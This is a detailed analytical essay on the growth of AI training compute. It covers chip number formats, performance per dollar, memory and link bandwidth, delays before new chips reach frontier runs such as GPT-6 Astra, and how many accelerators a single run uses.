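A100 in BF16 (312) → H100 in BF16 (989): 3.17x

H100 in BF16 (989) → H100 in FP8 (1,980): 2.0x

Together they make 6.3x. In log terms, the format accounts for 38% and everything else about the new chip for 62%.

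This separation works less well for newer chips. From the GB200 to Rubin, the peak rises only 1.6x in BF16 but 3.5x in FP8, because Nvidia concentrated on the shorter formats. A developer that moved from BF16 on the GB200 to FP8 on Rubin would gain 7x in all. The share of that gain due to the format depends on whether we count the change of format or the change of chip first, and neither order is more correct. The change of format contributes 2x, or 36% of the gain, if we count it first, on the GB200, and 4.4x, or 76%, if we count it second, on Rubin.

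Because Rubin gains more speed from short number formats, wrongly guessing which format a developer used also causes a larger error. Epoch AI assumes 16 bits by default when the format is undisclosed. If the run actually used FP8, the assumed peak performance is half the correct figure on H100s, but would be less than a quarter of it on Rubin.

Switching to a number format with fewer bits raises performance only once, however large the gain. A developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 gets more arithmetic from every chip from then on, but next year's growth has to come from another source. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together raise performance about 8x if each doubles it, as is usual. A developer that already trains in FP8 has made two of those halvings.

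Training with fewer than 4 bits per number would be difficult. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only 4, while training depends on many small corrections. If the nearest available values are 1 and 1.5, adding 0.01 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and the correction is lost. Developers can keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use short numbers only for the multiplications. They can also give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, so that the few available values cover the range of numbers in that block.

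Such remedies offset more of the savings as number formats get shorter. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, the overhead is half a bit per number, which adds an eighth to the storage at 4 bits and a quarter at 2 bits. The circuits that add up the products also have to work at higher precision than the inputs, so they don't shrink in proportion. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible, on both physical and functional grounds, that formats can keep getting shorter. They didn't test training at low precision, so this is a judgment rather than a measured limit, but the arithmetic supports it. Even if 2-bit training worked, formats could be halved only once more, to 1 bit.

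### Performance per dollar

Price-performance is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its purchase price. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI combined two datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew 1.33x a year. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the sample that researchers had used to train milestone models, but they suspected that this faster rate reflected AI labs moving toward better products over time. The data end before the H100, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

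Cottier and colleagues use an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.38x a year. It comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study, which had prices for 33 AI chips. The study used release prices where they existed. For chips available only for rent, such as TPUs, it estimated prices from Google Cloud's prices by assuming a 40% profit margin. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on its hardware database, is 1.35x, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. The 1.37x that some papers quote is well inside that interval.

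To compare leading GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusts for inflation. The result is closer to what a developer pays than the price of a GPU alone, because a GPU needs the rest of the server to train a model. These prices exclude electricity and cooling, and Our World in Data gives the same warning about its version of the series.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured performance and price for the same family of chips, so their figures give the clearest comparison between growth in performance and growth in performance per dollar. FP16 performance grew 1.62x a year, but performance per dollar grew 1.41x because release prices rose 1.15x a year before adjusting for inflation. For the top-performing GPU of each year, performance grew faster, at 1.69x a year, but prices rose 1.23x, so performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly, at about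 1.37x.

The earlier finding that the price of a chip-hour was roughly flat or falling seems to conflict with rising chip prices, but this may be partly because its cost data include TPUs. Without TPUs, costs grew 3x a year. Dividing that by the 2.6x growth in chip-hours gives a price increase of 1.15x a year, the same as the rise in release prices. This match is only weak evidence because the samples differ so much.

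Actual chip prices are hard to determine because Nvidia typically announces no official retail price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their GPUs from their price analysis for lack of data. Pilz and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, with an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. This gives a rough benchmark of $35,000 per chip.

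A comparison between the H200 and the B300, a later version of Blackwell, shows what a new generation does to value for money. The H200 has the same peak performance as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times its "total processing performance", the measure in US export controls, but only 2.57 times as much per dollar. This implies that the B300 costs 1.38 times as much. Total processing performance multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an ordinary doubling of speed from halving the format earns no credit. The same price ratio can be applied to plain FLOP/s:

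| Comparison of H200 with B300 | Performance | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 on both | 2.3x | 1.7x |
| Total processing performance | 3.5x | 2.6x |
| FP8 on the H200, FP4 on the B300 | 7.1x | 5.1x |

The B300 is 1.7 to 5.1 times better value, depending on whether the developer can train in FP4, and the choice of format affects this comparison more than the price does.

Memory is one reason chips are getting more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, improved by at most 8% a year, compared with 41% for FP16 arithmetic. Designers therefore have to spend a growing share of the budget on memory if they want it to keep up with arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

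### Memory and links between chips

A chip has to wait for data before it can do arithmetic on it, so doubling its peak arithmetic speed alone doesn't double training speed. Suppose one round of training takes 100 milliseconds, with 70 spent on arithmetic and 30 waiting for data. A new chip with twice the peak speed but the same memory and links would need 35 + 30 = 65 milliseconds, making it 1.54 times as fast. Doubling the peak speed again would make training only another 1.37 times as fast.

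A chip waits for data less often when it does more operations with each byte it fetches. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs to do about 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. In a 16-bit format, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6n² bytes, so the chip does at most n/3 operations per byte. The matrices must therefore be at least 900 numbers wide to keep the H100 busy. Large models use bigger matrices than that, so their main multiplications usually do enough operations per byte. Simpler steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, do far too few to keep any of these chips busy.

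The H100 does twice as many operations per second in FP8, but each number also takes up half as many bytes, so the minimum width is still 900 if all three matrices are in FP8. Shorter formats therefore reduce memory traffic as well as speeding up the arithmetic, although the benefit is smaller if some data stays in a longer format.

Over the long run, chips' memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than their peak performance. Epoch AI found in 2023 that bandwidth doubled about every 4 years and peak performance every 2.3. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, bandwidth grew 1.23x a year and FP16 performance grew 1.62x. The latest chips are a partial exception. The Blackwell column in the table below is for the GB300, with bandwidth and power from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between neighboring GPUs. The last row applies the matrix calculation to each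 chip.

| | H100 | GB300, per GPU | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 peak, trillion FLOP/s | 1,980 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.3 | 8 | 22 |
| NVLink bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rated power, watts | 700 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Minimum matrix width in FP8 | 900 | 940 | 1,190 |

In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 6.7-fold, BF16 performance rose 4-fold, and FP8 performance rose almost 9-fold. Rubin therefore has more memory bandwidth per operation than the H100 for training in BF16, but somewhat less for training in FP8.

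Links between chips are the bigger concern for FP8 training. NVLink bandwidth rose only 4-fold over the same period, less than half as much as FP8 performance. Nvidia has compensated in part by connecting more GPUs with NVLink, up from eight in an H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell rack. But a large training run needs many racks, and data moves between them over a slower network. According to SemiAnalysis, each GPU in a GB200 rack has a network connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, 18 times as much.

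## The delay before new chips reach frontier runs

A faster chip doesn't increase training compute until a developer trains a model on it. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, just after Nvidia announced the A100, but had trained it on V100s, a design then three years old. For Nvidia's later generations, about 17 to 30 months have passed between a chip's announcement and an early frontier model trained on it.

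### Delay and average age

The delay is the time from a chip's release to the release of the first frontier model trained on it. The average age of the chips in use is usually higher, because developers keep training on a chip long after its first frontier model. For example, if a chip's first frontier model comes out one year after the chip and its last comes out after four years, with the others spread evenly in between, the delay is one year but the average age is 2.5 years. Epoch AI also tracks a chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the last known frontier model trained on it, which is four years in this example.

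The best-known figure on chip age comes from a spring 2023 analysis done under a mentoring program with Epoch AI researchers. It started with 746 training runs, but most lacked a training time, and only 95 remained. On average, these runs used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date and got about half as many FLOP/s per dollar as the best hardware available. This gap is consistent with price-performance growing 1.33x a year, which amounts to a 2.1-fold improvement in 2.54 years. Bigger runs didn't use newer chips. Their GPUs were on average 2.53 years out of date for runs longer than 100 hours and 3 years for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP.

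But a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP is low. Google's GNMT had used 66 times as much in 2016, so most of the sample was probably academic or mid-sized work, and all of it predates the boom in spending that followed ChatGPT. The 2.54-year figure is a reasonable estimate of the delay for ordinary researchers before 2023, but weak evidence about the delay for frontier runs today.

### Delays by generation

The table measures the delay from the chip's public announcement to the model's release. It uses the announcement because that date is rarely disputed, and the release because developers seldom disclose when a run began.

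| Chip | Announced | Shipping in volume | Early frontier model | Model released | Delay from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | May 2017 | late 2017 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 28 months |
| A100 | May 2020 | mid-2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Nvidia and Microsoft) | October 2021 | 17 months |
| H100 | March 2022 | October 2022 | Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 20 months |
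| GB200 | March 2024 | early 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), partly on older chips | December 2025 | 21 months |
| GB200 | March 2024 | early 2025 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 30 months |
| TPU v4 | May 2021 | 2021, inside Google | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 11 months |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | April 2025 | late 2025 | unconfirmed | – | – |

The delays for the older chips are upper limits, since a less well-documented model may have qualified earlier. This matters most for the V100, because in 2018 and 2019 a model could reach the top ten with a fairly small cluster.

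The delay from announcement shows no clear trend after the V100. The delay from volume shipment fell from about two years for the V100 to 17 months for the A100 and about a year for the H100. For the GB200, it was also about a year if GPT-5.2 counts, and more than a year and a half if only Astra does. Part of the recent delay from announcement is due to Nvidia now announcing chips well before it can deliver them. The A100 was already shipping when Nvidia presented it, but customers waited about seven months for the H100 and longer for the GB200. Release dates in databases can also be too early. Epoch AI dates one version of the GB200 to June 2024, when no developer could have built a large cluster of them.

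The TPU v4's short delay is also partly an artifact, because Google makes TPUs for its own use and can start training on them before announcing them. Even so, Google doesn't always use its newest chip. It trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, on the TPU v4, although by Google's account the newer v5e had 2.3 times the price-performance for training language models. Data Center Dynamics suggested that Google probably had the v5e before officially announcing it, but not in large enough quantities for Ultra.

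### Which recent models used new chips

OpenAI's models have the clearest record. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Nvidia reported that they were trained on H100s. For GPT-5.2, Nvidia lists both GB200 systems and Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, but doesn't give the split. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that Nvidia says OpenAI trained entirely on GB200s. OpenAI confirms the hardware in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), but doesn't give a compute figure or say whether it pretrained a new model or developed an existing one further, so this may not have been a frontier run by training compute.

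GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. OpenAI trained it at its site in Abilene, Texas, which runs GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, claims it can navigate your messy prompts* also lists the newer GB300 as training hardware. If OpenAI did a substantial part of the training on GB300s, the delay from that chip's release in August 2025 to the model's release was about eight months. A shorter delay would make sense because the GB300 is an improved version of the same generation and fits the same type of 72-GPU rack.

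The evidence that GPT-6 Astra was a frontier run is much stronger. OpenAI described it as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified the GPUs as Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026). At 40% utilization, 100,000 GB200s would match Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days. Neither the utilization nor the length of Astra's run is public, so this shows only that the cluster was big enough for a run of that size.

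It is harder to tell which chip generation Google used to train its recent models. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that Google trained Gemini 3, released in November 2025, entirely on TPUs, but doesn't identify the generation. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, Google claims that it trains its models on the newest TPU generations, but doesn't name a model. Gemini 3 may have been trained on Ironwood, but Techzine described Ironwood as a chip built specifically for inference, and Google has since split its next generation into separate training and inference chips.

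### Number formats spread more slowly

Developers can own chips that support a shorter number format for years before they train in it. In Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users within two years, reached half of models around year three and became the default within five. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the format from papers and code, and found it for 272 of 837 notable models. The method made 8 errors on 194 entries that had been labelled by hand. The missing models are a bigger concern than these errors, because many prominent recent developers disclose too little to identify the format, and early adopters tend to be near the top of the compute range.

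FP8 doesn't seem to be spreading faster than FP16 and BF16 did. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that it could become the standard by around 2028, six years after the H100 introduced hardware support for it. But Inflection AI used FP8 to train Inflection-2 in 2023, and DeepSeek used it to train V3 in 2024. DeepL, a translation company well below the frontier in compute, has also moved its pretraining from BF16 to FP8. The first large FP8 models therefore came within about two years of the hardware, a delay similar to that of early FP16 and BF16 users.

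Others hesitated partly because FP8's real gain was smaller than the doubling in peak performance. In H100 benchmarks reported by SemiAnalysis for a model the size of GPT-3, utilization at the end of 2024 was 54% in BF16 but only 39.5% in FP8. Multiplying these rates by peak performance gives about 534 trillion useful FLOP/s in BF16 and 782 trillion in FP8, a 1.46x improvement. Developers had to weigh that gain against the risk that less precise arithmetic would spoil a very expensive run.

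FP4 is at an earlier stage. In September 2025, Nvidia researchers described training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about one seven-hundredth of Grok 4's total. The run shows that 4-bit training can work at a useful size, but no developer has publicly confirmed using it for one of the largest runs. Epoch AI thinks 4-bit training may eventually become the main format, but considers stability still a problem.

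### Where the time goes

The first cause is the production ramp. Factories make a new chip in small volumes at first, while a frontier run needs tens of thousands of identical chips in one place and every other large customer wants them too. A research group can train on the first few hundred chips, but a frontier developer that wants 100,000 has to wait for production to catch up, as Google apparently would have had to with the v5e.

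The chips also need a data center. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s fills nearly 1,400 racks, which need buildings, power, networking and liquid cooling. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data center program, in January 2025 and released GPT-5.5, trained at the program's flagship site, 15 months later. Construction can overlap with the production ramp, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the two, but the run has to wait for whichever finishes last.

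New chips then arrive with immature software. Engineers must rewrite the low-level programs that split up matrix multiplications and move data, and the first versions leave much of the hardware idle. SemiAnalysis found that H100 training throughput rose 57% during 2024 from software improvements alone, well over a year after the chip began shipping. The same process has started with Rubin. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported in July that Rubin systems were still in early bring-up, the stage at which engineers get new hardware working. Rubin's lead over the GB200 on inference was larger when they used the GB200's results from its own bring-up in 2025 instead of its newer results, so the GB200 had improved considerably since then.

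Early faults can be worse than slow software, because the chips in a training run wait for one another and one failure can stop them all. The GB200 connects 72 GPUs through a shared backplane, the wiring at the back of the rack, which caused some of the downtime. In August 2025, 17 months after the GB200 was announced, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on it, because developers were still working through software and reliability problems. By April 2026, according to Nvidia, it and OpenAI had brought up the first 100,000-GPU GB200 cluster and completed several large runs. OpenAI's start seems to have been difficult too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer had heard that a hard start with Nvidia's hardware may have delayed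 very large models, and Brockman agreed.

Once the cluster works, the run takes weeks or months, and further training and testing follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that the company was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world, but he didn't name it. *GPT 6*, an online log of statements about OpenAI's plans, interpreted this as a reference to GPT-6, which would put almost six months between his remark and Astra's release. If he meant GPT-5.5, the gap was about six weeks.

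Finally, training competes with serving users for new chips, which often go to serving first. The first production-scale GB300 cluster, with more than 4,600 GPUs, was built for OpenAI's inference, according to Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*. Inference is an easier first use for an unreliable system, because a company can bring racks online one at a time and a fault in one needn't stop the others. Demand for serving is also growing fast. Google says it has to double its serving capacity every six months, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. That is 4x a year, compared with about 2.5x for the total computing power of all AI chips sold.

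### What a delay does to growth

A long delay makes frontier runs slower than they could be, but doesn't by itself slow their improvement. Suppose the best available chip gets 1.36x faster each year, Epoch AI's rate for 16-bit performance, and frontier developers always use the best chip from two years earlier. Their chips are then always 1.36² = 1.85 times slower than the newest ones, so the chips they use also get 1.36x faster each year.

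Growth changes only while the delay is changing. If the delay shrinks from two years to one over a five-year period, developers move through six years of chip progress in five:

| Delay over five years | Chip progress developers gain | Total increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at two years | 5 years | 4.65x | 1.36x |
| Shrinks from two years to one | 6 years | 6.33x | 1.45x |
| Grows from one year to two | 4 years | 3.42x | 1.28x |

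The boost can't last, since the delay can't shrink below zero. Once it stops shrinking, growth returns to 1.36x.

We can't tell from these growth rates whether the delay has changed, because the answer depends on which chips we compare with. Chips in frontier runs improved 1.41x a year, slightly faster than AI hardware in general, which would imply that the delay shrank by about six weeks a year. But the fastest Nvidia chips improved 1.54x a year from the V100 to the GB200, and compared with those, the same 1.41x would imply that the delay grew by more than two months a year.

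For an individual developer, chip performance improves in steps rather than at a smooth rate. A manufacturer releases a major new design every two or three years, and a developer that has paid for a large cluster will train several models on it. During that time, chip performance adds nothing to the developer's compute growth unless the developer switches to a shorter number format. When it moves to the next generation, it gets the whole gain at once. In 16-bit arithmetic, that gain was 2.5x from the V100 to the A100, 3.2x from the A100 to the H100, and 2.5x from the H100 to the GB200. A 2.5x step every two and a half years averages 1.44x a year.

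Trends across many developers smooth out some of these jumps because developers don't all switch chips at the same time. The jumps are easier to see in the very largest runs, which come from only one or two companies. Huang said that 400,000 more GPUs would come online after the ones used for Astra. If those are also GB200s and OpenAI uses the same number format, a larger run on them would gain no compute from better chips. The next jump would come with Rubin. If the delay is similar to the H100's 20 months, the first frontier model trained on Rubin would arrive between late 2027 and the summer of 2028.

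## The number of accelerators in one run

On a log scale, increases in the number of chips account for about 41% of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, more than any other factor. A run may use only part of a cluster, and a cluster may fill only part of a site, so chips per run, cluster performance and site capacity have to be tracked separately. News reports often illustrate the growth with the size of the newest data center, which doesn't show how many chips a single run used.

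### Records for a single run

Google used 800 GPUs for NASv3 in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, 2024, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). That is a 20-fold increase, or about 1.46x a year.

Neither end of this comparison is ideal. NASv3 was a search for good network designs, and its GPUs trained hundreds of small candidate networks in parallel instead of one large model. Llama 3.1 405B wasn't the largest run of its time by number of chips. Rahman notes that Google used more chips (TPUs) for Gemini Ultra, though it didn't publish the number. Transformer reports that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 A100s, according to leaked data.

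OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake because that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI's Aidan Clark specified that the GPUs were used for pretraining, according to 吕 (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

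In 2025 xAI said it had used its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster for reinforcement learning on Grok 4, but it didn't specify whether a single run ever occupied the whole cluster. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. This work is easier to spread across many chips than pretraining is, because many of the chips only generate attempts and don't have to exchange results in every round.

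The number of chips grew at least fourfold, or 1.49x a year, in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra. At the 1.69x a year that Epoch AI found for frontier runs since 2018, Astra would have used about 155,000 GPUs. "More than 100,000" could mean that many, but OpenAI's record probably grew somewhat more slowly than the trend. Each GB200 GPU has two dies, so counting dies instead of GPUs makes the increase eightfold, or 1.82x a year.

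In this comparison, performance per chip grew more than the number of chips. Each GB200 has eight times the peak 16-bit performance of an A100, and the number of chips rose fourfold, so their combined peak rose 32-fold. The increase in the number of chips accounts for 40% of that growth in log terms.

### Clusters are bigger than runs

Pilz and colleagues measured whole clusters, which they define as systems on one contiguous campus that can train large models. They fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic rose 2.5x a year, with 1.6x from more chips (90% interval 1.5x to 1.8x) and 1.6x from faster ones. The number of chips per cluster grew at close to the 1.69x a year for frontier runs, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

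The chip count of the largest cluster grew more slowly than that of the top ten. It rose from 27,648 V100s in the US government's Summit in January 2019 to 200,000 H100s and H200s in Colossus in March 2025, or only 1.38x a year. Summit was a scientific machine, and no AI developer was then training a model on nearly that many chips. Companies have since taken the lead, and the performance of their top clusters grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for government and academic ones.

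Pilz and colleagues also compared the performance of the largest company clusters with what the largest training runs needed. They calculated the need by dividing each run's compute by its duration and an assumed utilization of 40%. Throughout the period, the clusters had about ten times the performance needed. Some of this gap arises because the clusters' performance is given for the fastest format their chips support, often an 8-bit one, while most of the runs used 16 bits. Correcting for that could halve the gap.

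Developers have good reasons not to use all their chips for one run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 in all. He thought using around half of the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs them to serve users and run experiments.

The gap gives developers some room to enlarge runs faster than clusters, and there is weak evidence that they did. The performance needed for the largest runs grew 3.4x a year, while the performance of the largest company clusters grew 3.0x, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Even if the difference is real, a tenfold gap would take 18 years to close at those rates.

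### The largest sites

Computing power has grown fastest at individual data centers. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, measured in H100-equivalents based on each chip's peak 8-bit performance. Sites outpaced clusters partly because of the choice of unit and period, since company clusters grew 3.0x a year when Pilz and colleagues measured each chip in its fastest number format.

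The trend rests on few observations. The published data show nine successive records (ten according to the accompanying text) at five sites. They run from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Most of the estimates come from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects 80% of the record figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values. When it varied the data at random to reflect such errors, estimated growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

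By late November, Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, as it had forecast in June. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had also reached its forecast of about a million. Epoch AI had forecast that Prometheus would reach a million in October, but the site is missing from the top five, where fifth place has 637,000. Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate for Prometheus to below the level that made it a record holder. Fitting a line to the nine published records reproduces the 3.3x, and leaving out Prometheus's two records raises it only to 3.5x.

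Extending the trend line to late November gives about 1.4 million, so the actual record was somewhat lower than the trend. It was also below the 1.4 million forecast for Colossus 2 in 2026 in Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A third building should bring the site to 1.82 million in early 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, close to the trend line's 1.9 million for that date. An undiscovered larger site is possible but unlikely, because Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first and by September its data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

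Most of the growth in site capacity comes from adding chips. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Capacity therefore grew 11-fold, with 4.4 times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast. In log terms, the number of chips accounts for 62% of that growth. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* gives a higher count of 550,000 but doesn't explain the difference.

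| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Largest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a frontier run | since 2018 | 1.69x | more than 100,000 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Chips in a leading cluster | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.6x | 200,000 (Colossus, March 2025) |
| 16-bit performance of a leading cluster | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5x | 200,000 H100-equivalents (same) |
| 8-bit performance of the largest site | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3x | 1.11 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2, 2026) |

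### Why a record site isn't a record run

Colossus 2 shows why a site can have many more accelerators than a single training run uses. SpaceXAI installed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s in 2025, a second of 110,000 GB300s by spring 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s after that. It shares the site with Anthropic and the programming-tool maker Cursor. Even if one company had the whole site to itself, the chips might not all be on a network suitable for training a single model. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not they are networked together.

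A large site can also do many runs at once. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest in December 2025, could have completed 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That is about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, nearly the estimated total for Grok 4. A developer could use the site for one enormous run or for dozens of experiments.

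Astra is the best recent case for comparing a run with its site. Its 100,000 GB200s are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which was Abilene's entire estimated capacity from December 2025 until that capacity doubled in May 2026. The run may have used the whole site or about half of it, depending on when OpenAI pretrained Astra. It was about a third as large as the largest site in May 2026 and less than a quarter as large as Colossus 2 at Astra's release.

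Epoch AI projected in 2025 that, if trends held, the largest run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be ten times Astra's 250,000 and about 70% of the capacity of the largest site expected by late 2027.

### How one run is spread over many chips

A single chip has too little memory to train a large model, and is also too slow. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the parameters. That comes to about 6.5 terabytes, which would fill 81 H100s and leave no memory for processing text.

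Developers combine several ways of dividing the work, and each makes the chips exchange something different:

| Method | What is divided | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch of examples | corrections for every parameter | once per round |
| Tensor parallelism | each matrix | partial results of each multiplication | several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | the sequence of layers | output of the last layer in each group | whenever examples pass to the next group |
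| Expert parallelism | specialized parts of a layer | individual tokens, sent out and returned | at every layer that has experts |

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among chips. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of each round, the groups average their corrections (called gradients) so that every copy changes in the same way. They can exchange most of the gradients while still calculating the rest.

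Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across chips. If two chips each hold half of a matrix's columns, each can calculate half of the output. But later steps depend on results from both halves, so the chips have to combine them before continuing. They do this so often that developers usually limit tensor parallelism to chips with the fastest links, within one server or rack.

With pipeline parallelism, the first group of chips holds the first few layers, the second group holds the next few, and so on. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and Meta divided them among 16 groups. In the simplest arrangement, data for each token crosses the 15 boundaries twice, once on the way forward to a prediction and once on the way back to work out the corrections. Tensor parallelism typically needs four exchanges in every layer, or about 500 in all. The drawback of a pipeline is that the last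 group has nothing to do until the first examples arrive, and the first group finishes early. If *p* groups pass along *m* small portions of the batch, the share of time they spend idle is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 4 groups of accelerators and a batch divided into 12 portions, each group is idle for 3/15, or 20%, of the time. Better schedules reduce the idle time, but dividing the batch into fewer portions always increases it.

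Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. This saves arithmetic, but chips have to send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and collect the results before training can continue. Nvidia says small delays add up until adding GPUs no longer makes training faster. Popular experts can also receive traffic from many chips at once and overload their links, according to Nvidia's account of a June 2026 benchmark. Nvidia sells networks meant to solve these problems, but the traffic follows from how the models work.

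Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with a 16-stage pipeline and eight-way tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server. Each copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and data parallelism across 128 copies brought the total to 16,384.

### Limits from batch size and communication

The easiest way to use more chips is to add copies of the model, but the copies have to split the batch between them. Late in training, Meta's batch for Llama 3.1 405B was about 16.8 million tokens, divided into 2,048 sequences, so each of the 128 copies had 16 sequences. With 2,048 copies, or 262,144 GPUs, each copy would have only one sequence, and a 16-stage pipeline would be mostly idle.

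Meta could have used a larger batch, but the benefit of doing so runs out. A batch gives an estimate of the best correction. More examples make the estimate more accurate, but at some point it is already good enough. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this with a "critical" batch size, and their model gives two simple formulas:

examples needed ÷ minimum examples = 1 + batch ÷ critical batch

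rounds needed ÷ minimum rounds = 1 + critical batch ÷ batch

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of rounds. If the developer makes the batch ten times larger and uses ten times as many chips, the number of rounds falls only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum. Training becomes at most 1.8 times as fast, but the number of examples rises from 2 to 11 times the minimum. Processing the additional examples would count as training compute, so reported FLOP would rise 5.5-fold for a model of the same quality.

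The critical batch size generally rises as a model improves, which is why developers often enlarge the batch during training. Meta started with a batch of 4 million tokens, increased it to 8 million early on, and doubled it to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training.

If the batch stays the same, adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic per round, but the copies of the model still have to exchange a correction for every parameter. At the speed Meta reported, each round on 16,384 GPUs took about six seconds. On 160,000 GPUs, the arithmetic would take about 0.6 seconds, and it would be much harder to fit the exchange into that time. Meta saw a mild version of this when it doubled from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same batch size. Each GPU's useful speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so training became only 1.86 times as fast.

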